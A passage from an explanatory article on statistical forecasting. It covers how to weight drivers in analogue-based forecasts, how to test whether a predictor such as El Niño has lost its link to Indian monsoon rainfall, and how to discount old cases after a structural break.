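The pear grower knew the effects, but most forecasters have to estimate them. A forecaster relying on judgment can estimate each effect in units of the outcome, for example how many tonnes one more frost night would now reduce the harvest by. Other people can then question the number, and the forecaster can use facts from outside the case library, such as a trial of frost fans elsewhere.

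Weather forecasters usually choose a handful of drivers and search for the weights that would have worked best. Hu and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the weights and that trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With 11 possible weights for each driver, five drivers give about 161,000 combinations and ten give about 26 billion. So forecasters use few drivers, although weather models calculate hundreds.

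### Estimating driver weights from past outcomes

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, treat the driver weights as unknowns to estimate from the cases themselves. One of their examples is a homeowner who wants to estimate a house's sale price from the prices of other houses that each differ from it in some way.

1. Choose trial driver weights and convert distance into similarity, for example with $s = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences.
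2. Predict each past outcome as the similarity-weighted average of the outcomes before it.
3. Adjust the driver weights until the predictions fit the past outcomes as closely as possible.

The driver weights don't have to add up to one, so the same fit also sets the bandwidth. Raising all the weights together reduces the influence of distant cases. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (2011), by the same three economists, shows that with a Gaussian kernel, a driver weight of $w$ corresponds exactly to a bandwidth of $1/\sqrt{2w}$ for that driver. A weight of zero makes the bandwidth infinite, so that driver has no effect.

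The method assumes that similarity works the same way throughout the record, so a library that spans a break produces one compromise weight for both regimes. It also misses trends, because a similarity-weighted average falls within the range of past values even if the outcome has risen by one unit every year. A forecaster can partly avoid this second problem by predicting the change from the latest value instead of the level.

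Weights are also hard to choose when the library of past cases is small. With five harvests and ten possible drivers, very different sets of weights could fit the past equally well but give different forecasts for next year. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, ask whether the best-fitting similarity function is unique and how easy it is to find.

Relevance-based prediction, a method from finance, can follow a trend. In *Relevance-Based Prediction*, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington weight each past outcome by its relevance, which combines similarity with *informativeness*, or how unusual a case's drivers were. Very frosty and very mild years are more informative about frost than average years. Both measures use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each driver by its spread and avoids counting closely related drivers twice.

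With a single driver, measured in standard deviations from its average, a past case's relevance is its driver value multiplied by the target's. If the target is at +2, a past case at +3 scores 6 and one at +1 scores only 2, although both are equally close to the target. A case at −2 scores −4, and this negative weight means that a below-average outcome raises the forecast. When the forecast uses every case, it matches that of ordinary linear regression, which can predict values outside the past range. When the forecaster keeps only the most relevant cases, the driver's estimated effect can differ from one target to another.

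The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on outcomes, so a useless driver can affect relevance as much as an important one. To address this, *Prediction with Incomplete Information* (2025) describes combining many predictions made from different sets of cases and drivers. A statistic called fit measures how reliable each prediction is. Standard regression statistics are a poor substitute when effects change. In *Relevance-Based Importance*, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2025) note that the t-statistic, a common measure of a driver's importance, has no clear interpretation if the driver's relation to the outcome shifts with conditions.

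### Learning driver weights with a neural network

A climate forecaster may have thousands of drivers, one for each point on a map of temperatures. In 2023 Jamin Rader and Elizabeth Barnes introduced a way to learn a weight for every point. *AI-Informed Model-Analogs for Understanding Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Jet Stream...* (Landsberg, Newman and Barnes, 2025) adapted it to forecasts one or two months ahead. A neural network takes two maps from climate simulations, multiplies both by the same grid of weights and calculates the average squared difference between the results. It uses that number to predict how far apart the two simulations will be later in the region of interest. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The average weight stays at 1, so raising the weight of one point lowers the weights elsewhere.

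For summer temperatures in the US Midwest, the learned weights raised the skill score on real observations by 51% over the simpler methods. The score measures improvement over a forecast of the seasonal average, and Landsberg and colleagues describe the skill as modest. Because the increase is relative, a rise from only 4% to 6% would count as 50%. For winter winds over the North Atlantic, where the task was to choose among three classes, the accuracy score rose by only 1% on observations. The best number of analogues was 50 for temperature and 400 for winds. Averaging too many temperatures pulls the forecast towards the seasonal average, a problem that a majority vote among classes doesn't have.

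Fernandez and Barnes (2025), in *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework*, used the approach for forecasts one to ten years ahead and found that the weights depend on how far ahead the forecast is. The part of the Pacific where El Niño develops had some weight in one-year forecasts for the Amazon, southern India and the African Great Lakes, but none by the second year. In longer forecasts, the weight moved to places with a clear warming trend. A driver weight that works for next year may therefore not work for the next decade.

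These networks need far more cases than most forecasters have. Fernandez and Barnes used more than 100,000 simulated years from 29 climate models. Retraining the weights on real observations from 1956 to 1998 barely changed skill, perhaps because about forty years of data were too few to correct the simulations' errors.

Other methods learn the distance without producing a readable list of driver weights. Hu and colleagues trained a network on sets of three old forecasts to place the two followed by more similar weather closer together. The learned distance generally beat the standard formula and made better use of a larger archive.

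A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, can produce case weights directly. Each tree repeatedly splits the past cases into groups with similar outcomes, and a past case gains weight whenever it ends up in the same group as the target. The trees tend to split more often on drivers that separate the outcomes well. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, point out that a forest can't predict more rain than the heaviest in its records. They fitted a mathematical curve to the forest's output to cover more extreme storms.

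### Better analogues, slightly better forecasts

In *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) tested how much learning which analogues to use improves a forecast. They started from the conventional method, which picks the past stretches of data that correlate most strongly with the latest stretch. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, but ignores their level and the size of their movements. Stretches that look alike can also continue differently.

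The researchers therefore trained a network on past stretches whose continuations they already knew, teaching it to give the highest rank to the candidates whose own continuations were most similar. When making a new forecast, the network used only data from before the forecast date. Across six datasets and four forecast lengths, the ten analogues it chose had a squared error 26.7% lower on average than the ten most correlated ones.

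They then mixed the average of the ten analogues into forecasts from five existing models that don't use analogues. This reduced the forecasts' squared error by only 1.41% on average. Of 120 combinations of dataset, forecast length and model, 79 improved, 15 stayed the same and 26 got worse.

| Dataset | Reduction in analogues' error (%) | Reduction in final forecast's error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 49.9 | 2.39 |
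| Electricity use | 37.3 | 0.40 |
| Electricity transformer | 30.3 | −0.75 |
| Road traffic | 24.9 | 0.51 |
| Solar power | 11.4 | 5.55 |
| Exchange rates | 6.3 | 0.35 |

Part of the gap comes from the different baselines. The 26.7% improvement is over analogues chosen by correlation, while the 1.41% is over trained models that had already learned from the same history. Better analogues help such a model only if they add information it hasn't already learned. They probably did so for solar power, where a small improvement in the analogues accompanied the largest improvement in the forecasts.

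The analogues also had limited influence on the result. Choi and colleagues used earlier data to choose the analogues' share of each final forecast, from 0 to 20%. At 20%, the squared error of the analogue average is multiplied by $0.2^2 = 0.04$ in the combined squared error. If nothing else changes, reducing the analogue average's squared error by 26.7% lowers the combined squared error by only about 1% of the analogue average's original squared error. The best share was the 20% maximum in 59 of the 120 combinations, so a higher limit might have helped, but the best share was zero in 15.

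The average of the analogues can also get worse when the individual analogues improve. Suppose one analogue is 4 units too high and another is 4 too low. Their average squared error is 16, but their mean is exactly right. Replacing them with two analogues that are each 3 units too high reduces the average squared error to 9 but makes the mean 3 units too high. Something similar happened when a simpler version of the network was tested on road traffic forecasts 96 hours ahead. The individual analogues' error fell from 0.875 to 0.863, while the error of their average rose from 0.612 to 0.619.

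Much of the 26.7% may reflect how poor a baseline correlation was. Choi and colleagues also tried a simple distance that needs no training. They subtracted the last value from each stretch, then added up the squared differences. This distance reduced the analogues' error by 26.25% compared with correlation, and the trained network beat it in only 7 of 24 comparisons.

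## Testing whether a driver has lost its predictive value

The pear grower knew that the fans had halved the damage from frost, but most forecasters aren't told when a driver's effect has changed. When a driver that used to predict well starts to predict badly, they have to judge whether its relationship to the outcome has changed or the errors are due to chance.

### Correlations over a moving window

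The usual evidence is a moving-window correlation. The forecaster calculates the correlation between driver and outcome for years 1 to 21, then for years 2 to 22, and so on, and plots the results. If the correlation drifts towards zero, the driver seems to be losing its predictive value.

Each point on that curve is a rough estimate. To find its margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation $r$ into a quantity $z$ whose standard error depends only on the number of cases $n$:

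$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For 21 cases and a correlation of 0.6, $z$ is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.82. Comparing two windows is harder because both estimates contain error. If the correlation was 0.6 over one set of 21 years, it would have to fall to about 0.04 over the next 21 for the difference to reach the 5% level, where chance alone would produce so large a gap only one time in twenty.

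The curve also moves smoothly even when its changes are due only to chance, because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 21 years. One unusual year affects 21 windows in a row.

A correlation can fall even if the driver's effect stays the same. If the outcome is $bx$ plus noise, and the driver $x$ and the noise have standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$, the correlation is $b\sigma_x/\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$. If $b$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ all equal 1, the correlation is 0.71. Halving $\sigma_x$ lowers it to 0.45, so a series of mild springs, with little variation in frost, could make frost look unimportant.

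### El Niño and the Indian monsoon

Every few years the surface of the central and eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm, an event known as El Niño. India's summer monsoon often brings less rain when this happens. Over the 20th century and the first years of the 21st, the correlation between Pacific temperature and Indian summer rainfall was about −0.45. But in 1997 a strong El Niño coincided with near-normal rain, and the seasonal forecast was badly wrong.

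Krishna Kumar, Rajagopalan and Cane (1999) reported in *On the weakening relationship between the Indian monsoon and ENSO* that, in 140 years of records, the link between the two had broken down in recent decades. They suggested that one cause was a southeastward shift in the air circulation through which El Niño affects India. In 32-year windows, the correlation was roughly −0.4 early in the 20th century and about −0.55 between 1935 and 1980, reaching near −0.6 at its strongest. It then weakened to about −0.2. In 21-year windows the correlation varies more, and replacing a single year can change it by over 0.1.

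Gershunov, Schneider and Barnett (2001) tested whether chance could produce swings in the correlation between a driver and an outcome. They correlated series of random numbers over moving windows and found that these correlations varied more than the real one had.

Random numbers represent weather only crudely, and researchers later used a European seasonal forecasting model instead. The model simulated the monsoon 51 times for each year from 1980 to 2011, with all 51 runs starting on 1 May from almost the same observed conditions. The researchers built 10,000 possible 32-year histories by choosing one of the 51 runs at random for each year. The correlations ranged from −0.73 to 0.47, even though the background climate was the same in every history. In about 10% of random pairs of histories, the correlations differed by 0.4, the largest change in the real record.

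That model's typical correlation was only −0.27, and weaker correlations scatter more widely. By the formula for $z$, which doesn't depend on the model, a gap like the one between −0.6 and −0.2 would appear in about 6% of comparisons between two separate 32-year windows if the true correlation were constant. Both percentages apply to windows chosen in advance. Observers picked the most different ones from a whole century, so chance is a likelier explanation than either figure suggests. A real change is still possible, but the record can be explained without one.

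Studies using climate models haven't settled whether warming affects the link between El Niño and the Indian monsoon. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations climate panel, cited two models in which warming left it unchanged. *Reconsidering the relationship of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation and the Indian monsoon* (2018) used many runs of one model that differ only in their starting conditions, which makes it possible to measure the link across runs instead of across years. It found that the link strengthened between 1890 and 2005.

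More recent observational studies also dispute the breakdown. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021) describes a study led by Huang Ping that found the link had been recovering since about 2000. *Study finds global warming strengthens El Nino's impact on Indian monsoon* (Li, 2026) reports research by Zhao Yutong, Wang Tao and colleagues, who traced the apparent weakening to two years, 1983 and 1997. Extra moisture came from late warming of the Indian Ocean in 1983 and from unusual winds in 1997. Once the researchers allowed for those years, the link held throughout the record. They also found that each degree of El Niño warming reduced rainfall by 5.0% in 1902–1962 and by 6.6% in 1963–2023, and they attribute the stronger effect mainly to greenhouse gases.

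Excluding two years because they don't fit a pattern is risky. Other years may have had equally unusual winds that happened to reduce the rain and so strengthened the correlation. A fairer test would exclude years by a rule that ignores rainfall. The increase from 5.0% to 6.6% is also smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.9 points if the correlation was about −0.5 in each half of the record. The case for strengthening therefore rests mostly on climate models and physical reasoning. The case for a breakdown is weaker still, since it depends on a few decades and two unusual years.

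The 2026 monsoon shows how little evidence one season can add. During the season, The Free Press Journal's *When The Forecast Failed* reported that El Niño's expected influence had been blunted, but rainfall ended 12.6% below average, the worst result since 2015, according to Business Standard's *2026 monsoon ends with nearly 13% rain deficit, worst since 2015* (2026). NDTV's *India's 2026 Monsoon Journey* (2026) lists deficits in four earlier El Niño years but omits 1997, which was also an El Niño year.

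An all-India average may also combine regions that have changed in different ways. According to *El Niño, La Niña and the Monsoon*, El Niño's influence on rainfall has grown in the north and stayed steady in the south, while in central India storms and low-pressure systems now matter more.

### A break at a known date

If the date of a possible break comes from outside the data, such as the day the grower installed the fans, the test is simple. The forecaster fits one relation to all the cases, then fits separate relations before and after the date. Separate fits always leave smaller errors, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

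$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

$S$ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums from the separate fits, $n$ is the number of cases, and $k$ is the number of quantities estimated in each fit, which is two for a straight line (a level and a slope). Suppose there are 20 cases and fitting separate lines cuts the squared errors by 30%, from 100 to 70. Then $F$ is 3.43, just short of the 3.63 needed for significance at the 5% level.

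A significant $F$ doesn't show whether the level or the slope changed. To test for a change in the driver's effect alone, the forecaster can divide the difference between the two slopes by its standard error. Correlations can be compared in the same way, using $z$. The table gives the chance that this test detects a real fall at the 5% level when the date of the change is known and both periods have the same number of cases.

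| Cases in each period | Correlation falls from 0.6 to 0 | Correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15% |
| 20 | 52% | 30% |
| 40 | 85% | 56% |
| 80 | 99% | 86% |

With 10 cases on each side of the suspected change, the test misses a complete loss of predictive value three times out of four. Finding "no significant change" with so few cases is therefore very weak evidence that the driver still has predictive value.

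### A break at an unknown date

More often the forecaster suspects a break because the recent data look different. Testing the date that looks most suspicious is then unfair, because some date will look suspicious in any record. The remedy is to include the search in the test:

1. Set aside the first and last 15% of the cases as possible dates, so that both sides of every split have some data.
2. Run the known-date test at each remaining date.
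3. Keep the largest result and compare it with a higher threshold.

Anyone who dates a break from the data, as Epoch AI did for AI capabilities, needs a higher threshold to test it than someone who fixed the date in advance. For a change in a single quantity, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) gives a threshold of 8.85 instead of 3.84. These are squared values, so the difference between the two periods has to be about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96. With 40 cases in each period, the chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0 is then roughly 50% instead of 85%.

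The date with the largest result is also the best estimate of when the break happened, although it can easily be off by several years. In a 20-year record, the test can't place a break in the last three years, which are often the years the forecaster most wants to check.

### Has the driver's advantage changed?

A forecaster may care less about the driver's effect than about whether using the driver still improves forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, introduced two tests for this. The *fluctuation test* works as follows:

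1. Produce two forecasts of each past outcome, one that uses the driver and one that doesn't, such as the average of earlier outcomes. Each forecast may use only data from before its date.
2. For each case, subtract the squared error of the driver's forecast from that of the simple forecast. A positive difference $d_j$ means the driver helped.
3. Add up the differences in a moving window of $m$ cases and scale the total by its usual variation.
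4. Compare the largest value, ignoring its sign, with a threshold that allows for looking at many windows.

In symbols, the value for each window is

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j \in \text{window } t} d_j$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted if neighbouring ones are related. The threshold depends on the window's share of the record, and software by Krueger accepts windows from 10% to 90%. The forecasting models must train on a fixed early period or on a fixed number of recent cases, not on an ever-longer record.

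A significant result doesn't by itself show that anything changed. The test assumes that the two forecasts were equally accurate at every date, so a driver that always helped can also produce a significant result. The *one-time reversal test* measures the average advantage over the whole record separately from the change in advantage at an unknown date. In the 2009 version, the thresholds are 3.84 for the average advantage and 8.85 for the change.

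Suppose the driver's forecast is better by an average of 1 in the first half of the record and worse by an average of 1 in the second. Its average advantage over the whole record is zero, so a test of that average detects no difference. For a reversal exactly halfway, the change statistic is $n\delta^2/\hat\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of forecasts, $\delta$ is the size of the average difference in accuracy in each half, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If $\hat\sigma$ is 2, the statistic is 5 with 20 forecasts, which is too small to detect a change at an unknown date, and 10 with 40, which is large enough. Those 40 forecasts are in addition to the cases needed to train the models. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) proposes applying ordinary break tests to the same differences.

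A forecast's average error over a long period can hide a change in a driver's predictive value. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compared two monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate, one using the gap between British and American interest rates and one assuming no change. Over the whole period their squared errors were almost equal, at 0.0249 and 0.0245. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecast was more accurate in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

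The way a forecaster prepares the data can create a reversal. Giacomini and Rossi (2009) compared a model built on economic theory with purely statistical models of the European economy, using 145 quarters of data and 70-quarter windows. The theoretical model seemed to improve dramatically from the early 1990s. But the data had been detrended using a trend estimated from the whole record, including years after each window. When they estimated the trend within each window instead, the late advantage disappeared.

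Rossi recommends testing forecasts directly because a change in a driver's effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy. A run of mild springs may justify a simpler forecast for the apple grower, but it is a bad reason to discard the old frosty years. Someone deciding how to weight old cases needs to know whether the driver's effect and the forecast's accuracy have each changed.

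### A relation that changed or one that never held

If a forecaster tries 50 candidate drivers on 20 past outcomes, and none has any real connection with them, the best candidate will typically have a correlation of about 0.54, ignoring its sign. That would look significant if it were the only one tested. Its expected correlation over the next 20 cases is zero, so the driver seems to lose its predictive value just after it is discovered. A break test may detect a change even though nothing in the world has changed. Atlantic hurricane predictors that later failed may also have been chance correlations.

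Searching through many candidate drivers exaggerates even real relations, because the one that performs best has usually had some luck. A modest decline after discovery is therefore normal. An immediate collapse suggests that the relation never held, while many years of good real-time forecasts before the decline suggest that it did. In financial markets, however, a real pattern can also collapse quickly, because traders who learn of it can remove it by acting on it. Rossi cites work by Sullivan, Timmermann and White showing that some trading rules stopped working soon after publication. Traders may have removed the patterns, or the rules may never have worked, and timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

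A forecaster who knows how many candidates were in the search can measure how often it would find an equally strong correlation by chance. The forecaster shuffles the past outcomes, repeats the entire search, and records the best correlation, then repeats this process a thousand times. If the best correlation with shuffled outcomes is often as strong as the original driver's, the original evidence is weak.

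Records that nobody used in the search for a driver are better evidence. Infobae's *El cambio climático no solo aumenta la temperatura de los océanos* (2026) describes how Shawn Wang and colleagues studied the link between air circulation over the Pacific and temperatures in the Indian Ocean. They used 35 coral records, three tree-ring records and a stalagmite to reconstruct conditions across both oceans from 1631 to 1990. The link held for most of that time but weakened markedly after the mid-20th century. A link that lasted for centuries is unlikely to be a coincidence found by searching, so its recent weakening is probably a real change.

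That study also has evidence about the mechanism. The Indian Ocean has warmed by about 0.1 °C per decade since the 1950s, and the researchers believe this warming now outweighs the Pacific's influence. The link had weakened once before, between 1810 and 1850, when several large volcanic eruptions also disturbed the climate from outside. Such evidence is most useful when someone proposed the mechanism before seeing the break, or can measure the step that failed. Explanations proposed afterwards are much less useful. In the monsoon dispute, for example, researchers have used a warming climate to explain both a weaker link and a stronger one.

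Sometimes a driver predicts an outcome only because it stands in for another driver. *Epochal changes in Indian monsoon-ENSO precursors* (Krishna Kumar, Kleeman and colleagues, 1999) found that various early signs of the monsoon were related to it only when they were also related to El Niño. They were related to both from 1951 to 1990, but not from 1911 to 1950 or in the 1990s. The remedy in that case is to use El Niño itself. The problem can also be how a driver is measured. Deccan Herald's *Heat-rain double threat in India* reports that deep-ocean temperatures predict the monsoon more clearly than the surface temperatures forecasters have relied on. Forecasters who look for a new measure after the old one fails need the same safeguards against picking one that fits by chance.

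### A decision rule for small case libraries

With fewer than about 40 cases on either side of a suspected break, the forecaster's other knowledge usually matters more than the test. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 in ten old cases and 0.2 in ten recent ones. Those results are at most 1.5 times as likely if the true correlation changed as if it stayed the same. A forecaster who began with a 20% probability of a break should raise it to 28% at most. A grower who has just installed fans might begin at 80% and move to 86%.

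For a library of this size, a reasonable order of decisions is:

1. Look for a change in the mechanism that someone observed without consulting the outcomes, such as new equipment or a new law. If it should alter the driver's effect, treat the relation as changed from that date, even if the break test isn't significant.
2. If there is no such change, find out how the driver entered the forecast. If it won a search among many candidates and has no support from other records or an earlier theory, cut its driver weight for the whole record. Discounting only the old cases would leave a useless driver in the forecast.
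3. If the driver has that support and the only evidence against it is a run of misses, keep the relation and the old cases.
4. If the evidence is mixed, state a probability that the relation has changed and make both forecasts. With a 30% probability, a forecast of 80 tonnes under the old relation and 60 under a new one combine to 74. Report the two forecasts as well, because the harvest may be close to either of them.

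## Weighting old cases after a driver has changed

A forecaster who decides that a driver's effect has changed usually has many old cases and few new ones. The change adds error to estimates based on the old cases. Whether the old cases still help depends on the size of that error and on how much the forecaster can learn from the new cases alone.

### The two errors in an old case

Suppose the outcome is a driver $x$ multiplied by its effect $b$, plus chance. If the effect has changed from $b_{\text{old}}$ to $b_{\text{new}}$, then, leaving chance aside, an old outcome differs from the one the forecaster wants by

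$$b_{\text{old}}x_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}x_{\text{target}} = b_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{old}} - x_{\text{target}}) + (b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}})x_{\text{old}}$$

The two terms on the right are the mismatch error and the regime error described earlier. If the effect falls from 2 to 0.5 and $x$ is 3 in both cases, the mismatch error is zero because the cases match exactly. The old outcome was 6 and the right forecast is 1.5, so the old outcome is 4.5 too high as a forecast.

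A worse match can give a more accurate forecast by luck. An old case with $x = 1$ had an outcome of 2, which misses by only 0.5 because its mismatch error of −1 offsets most of its regime error of 1.5. A forecaster can't count on the two errors offsetting each other.

The regime error is also proportional to $x_{\text{old}}$, so it is zero for an old case in which the driver was zero. An apple harvest after a spring without frost is as useful for forecasting now as it was before the grower installed fans. Discounting every old year by its age would waste that information, so it makes more sense to discount the frosty years heavily and the mild ones little. A change in the general level of outcomes would add the same error to every old case.

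### How large a share the old cases should have

Old cases that match the target have similar driver values, so the change of regime shifts them all by about the same amount, $d$. Suppose there are $n_{\text{old}}$ old cases and $n_{\text{new}}$ new ones, and each outcome varies randomly with standard deviation $s$. The forecast gives a share $L$ to the average of the old cases and the rest to the average of the new ones. Its expected squared error is

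$$L^2\left(d^2 + \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{old}}}\right) + (1-L)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

A larger $L$ increases the first part and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero gives the best share:

$$L = \frac{s^2/n_{\text{new}}}{s^2/n_{\text{new}} + s^2/n_{\text{old}} + d^2}$$

With 4 new cases, 16 old ones, $s = 10$ and $d = 5$, the best share for the old cases is $25/(25 + 6.25 + 25) = 0.44$. The expected squared error is then 13.9, compared with 25 for the new cases alone and 21 for all 20 cases weighted equally. Chance variation in the target's own outcome adds 100 to each of these figures, so the best share reduces the total expected squared error by only about 9% compared with dropping the old cases.

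If $d$ is 20, the best share falls to 0.06 and the squared error is 23.6. Dropping the old cases would barely increase that error, while weighting all twenty cases equally would raise it to 261.

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the same result for individual cases. Each new case should count $1 + n_{\text{old}}d^2/s^2$ times as much as an old one, which is 5 times when $d$ is 5. The ratio rises with the number of old cases because they all share the same error, which also limits how much they can contribute together. The sixteen old cases here are worth 3.2 new ones, and no number of old cases would be worth more than $s^2/d^2 = 4$.

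Weighting all the cases equally beats dropping the old ones only if

$$d^2 < \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{new}}} + \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{old}}}$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages, so equal weighting beats dropping the old cases only if the shift is smaller than one standard error, or 5.6 in the example. Tests for a break usually require a difference of about two standard errors. Such a test would miss a real shift of 1.5 standard errors about two times in three, even though a shift that size makes equal weighting worse than dropping the old cases.

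Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same trade-off for regressions. They found that old data help more when the change is small, when there are few new cases and when outcomes have become noisier since then. In the example, if the standard deviation were 20 for the new cases and still 10 for the old ones, the best share for the old cases would rise from 0.44 to 0.76.

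The forecaster rarely knows $d$, but can reasonably replace $d^2$ with the square of the best guess for $d$ plus the square of that guess's uncertainty. If the guess is 5, give or take 5, this sum is 50, and the old cases' share falls to 0.31. The observed difference between the two averages is a bad substitute for $d$, because with so few new cases chance alone typically produces a difference of 5.6.

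### Rules for discounting old cases

Finding the best share requires a known break and a good estimate of its size. Forecasters who lack either can choose among several other rules.

| Rule | Formula | Use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the old cases | Equal weights after the break, zero before | Large change, known date, many new cases | Leaves too few cases, so the forecast is noisy |
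| Fixed window | $1/m$ for each of the latest $m$ cases | Repeated changes at unknown dates | Mixes two regimes until $m$ new cases have arrived |
| Exponential discounting | Weight proportional to $\gamma^{\text{age}}$, with $\gamma$ below 1 | Steady drift | Reacts slowly to a sudden change and discards good cases when nothing changes |
| Break-based weights | One weight per regime, in the ratio $1 : 1 + n_{\text{old}}d^2/s^2$ | Well-measured break | A wrong date puts heavy weight on the wrong cases |
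| Drifting coefficients | $\hat b_{\text{next}} = \hat b + K(y - \hat b x)$ after each case | Effects that drift at different speeds | Mistakes noise for change when many effects can drift |
| Averaging | Mean of forecasts from several windows or models | Unknown date and size | Keeps poor forecasts in the mix after a large, obvious change |

Exponential discounting isn't arbitrary if the level of outcomes really drifts. Pesaran and colleagues show that when the level takes a small random step before each case, the best weights in a long record are close to exponential, with

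$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\delta^2}{2} - \delta\sqrt{1 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the typical size of a step divided by $s$. If a typical step is a tenth of the random variation, $\gamma$ is about 0.90, a case's weight halves every seven cases, and the effective number of cases is about 20. If a typical step is half the random variation, $\gamma$ is 0.61 and the effective number is only about 4.

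After a sudden break, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long record, cases from before the break still carry 66% of the weight once four new cases have arrived, and 12% after twenty. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces their weight faster, but it also keeps discounting useful cases more heavily long after the break.

Drifting coefficients apply the same idea to effects by moving the estimated effect $\hat b$ by a fraction $K$ of the latest error after each case. Suppose the estimate is 2, the driver is 3 and the outcome is 1.5 instead of the predicted 6. With $K = 0.1$, the estimate falls by 0.45 to 1.55. Forecasters usually calculate $K$ with the Kalman filter, which makes it larger when the current estimate is uncertain and zero when the driver is zero, since such a case contains no evidence about the effect. The estimated effects of different drivers can also change at different speeds, so the apple grower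 could let the effect of frost change quickly while keeping most of the evidence from old years about rain.

When weights are based on a break, Pesaran and Timmermann choose how far back to start and weight every case after that date equally. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, instead keep every case and give each regime its own weight, which reduced squared error in simulations.

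Both approaches need a date for the break. Pesaran and colleagues calculate that getting the date wrong generally does more harm than getting the size of the change wrong, and they propose averaging the best weights over the possible dates. Suppose there are twenty cases, $d$ is half of $s$, and the break is equally likely to have come after case 12 or case 16. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 2.5% to each of the first twelve cases, 5.9% to each of the next four and 11.5% to each of the last four.

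A forecaster can also average forecasts made from windows of past data of different lengths. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest holding back the latest few outcomes and using each window to predict them. The forecaster can then use the window with the smallest error, which may work well after a large, clear break, or average the forecasts from all the windows, which is likely to work better after a small one. The weights in the average can be inversely proportional to each window's squared error, so two windows with squared errors of 20 and 30 would have weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

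The next table gives the expected squared error for some of these rules in the earlier example, where the latest four of twenty cases come from the new regime and $s$ is 10. The errors again exclude the target's own chance variation.

| Rule | $d = 0$ | $d = 5$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty cases equally | 5.0 | 21.0 | 261.0 |
| New cases only | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Latest eight cases | 12.5 | 18.8 | 112.5 |
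| Exponential discounting, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 11.4 | 15.4 | 76.2 |
| Average of windows of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 cases | 7.7 | 15.1 | 125.8 |
| Share of 0.44 for old cases | 9.0 | 13.9 | 88.0 |
| Best share for the true $d$ | 5.0 | 13.9 | 23.6 |

When $d$ is 5, averaging over five windows does better than the best single window, which has a length of eight, and it does so without using the date or size of the break. If nothing has changed, averaging is also much safer than dropping the old cases. But with a shift of 20, every rule that keeps a large share of old cases does badly. A forecaster who suspects a shift that large should prioritize finding out whether it happened.

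### What comparisons of the rules have found

Pesaran and colleagues compared several rules for weighting 100 past cases when a change occurred just before the last five, assuming that the forecaster knew the date and size of the change. When the change was half as large as the random variation, the best weights reduced the squared error by 9.9% compared with equal weights. The best single window reduced it by 6.1%, averaging over windows by 3.4%, and dropping the old cases by 2.9%. When the change was twice as large as the random variation, the best weights reduced the squared error by 74.2% and dropping the old cases by 74.0%, while averaging over windows reduced it by only 17.1%. The squared errors used for these percentages include the target's own chance variation.

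In practice the forecaster has to estimate the date of the break, and the ranking of methods can reverse. In simulations with small changes, weights averaged over possible break dates did best because they don't depend on a poor estimate of the date. Large changes are easier to date, so rules that rely on an estimated date did better when the change was large. Under steady drift, exponential discounting did well if the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the data, though the averaged weights sometimes did better.

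Pesaran and colleagues then forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as the driver. They could not estimate the breaks accurately enough, and forecasts that relied on estimated dates did poorly. The weights averaged over possible break dates gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and it was statistically significant.

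In other work on economic data, averages over models have also often ranked among the best methods, and fixed windows and exponential discounting among the worst, though some economists recommend fixed windows. Rossi's advice to compare forecasts directly when choosing drivers is useful for choosing weighting rules too. The forecaster can run each rule at a series of past dates, using only the data available at the time, and see which would have had the smallest errors. With only a few new cases, though, that comparison will be noisy, and an average over several rules is a sensible default.

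### Correcting the old outcomes

Discounting reduces the influence of a wrong number. Sometimes the forecaster can correct the number instead, as the pear grower could by halving the frost damage in old harvests:

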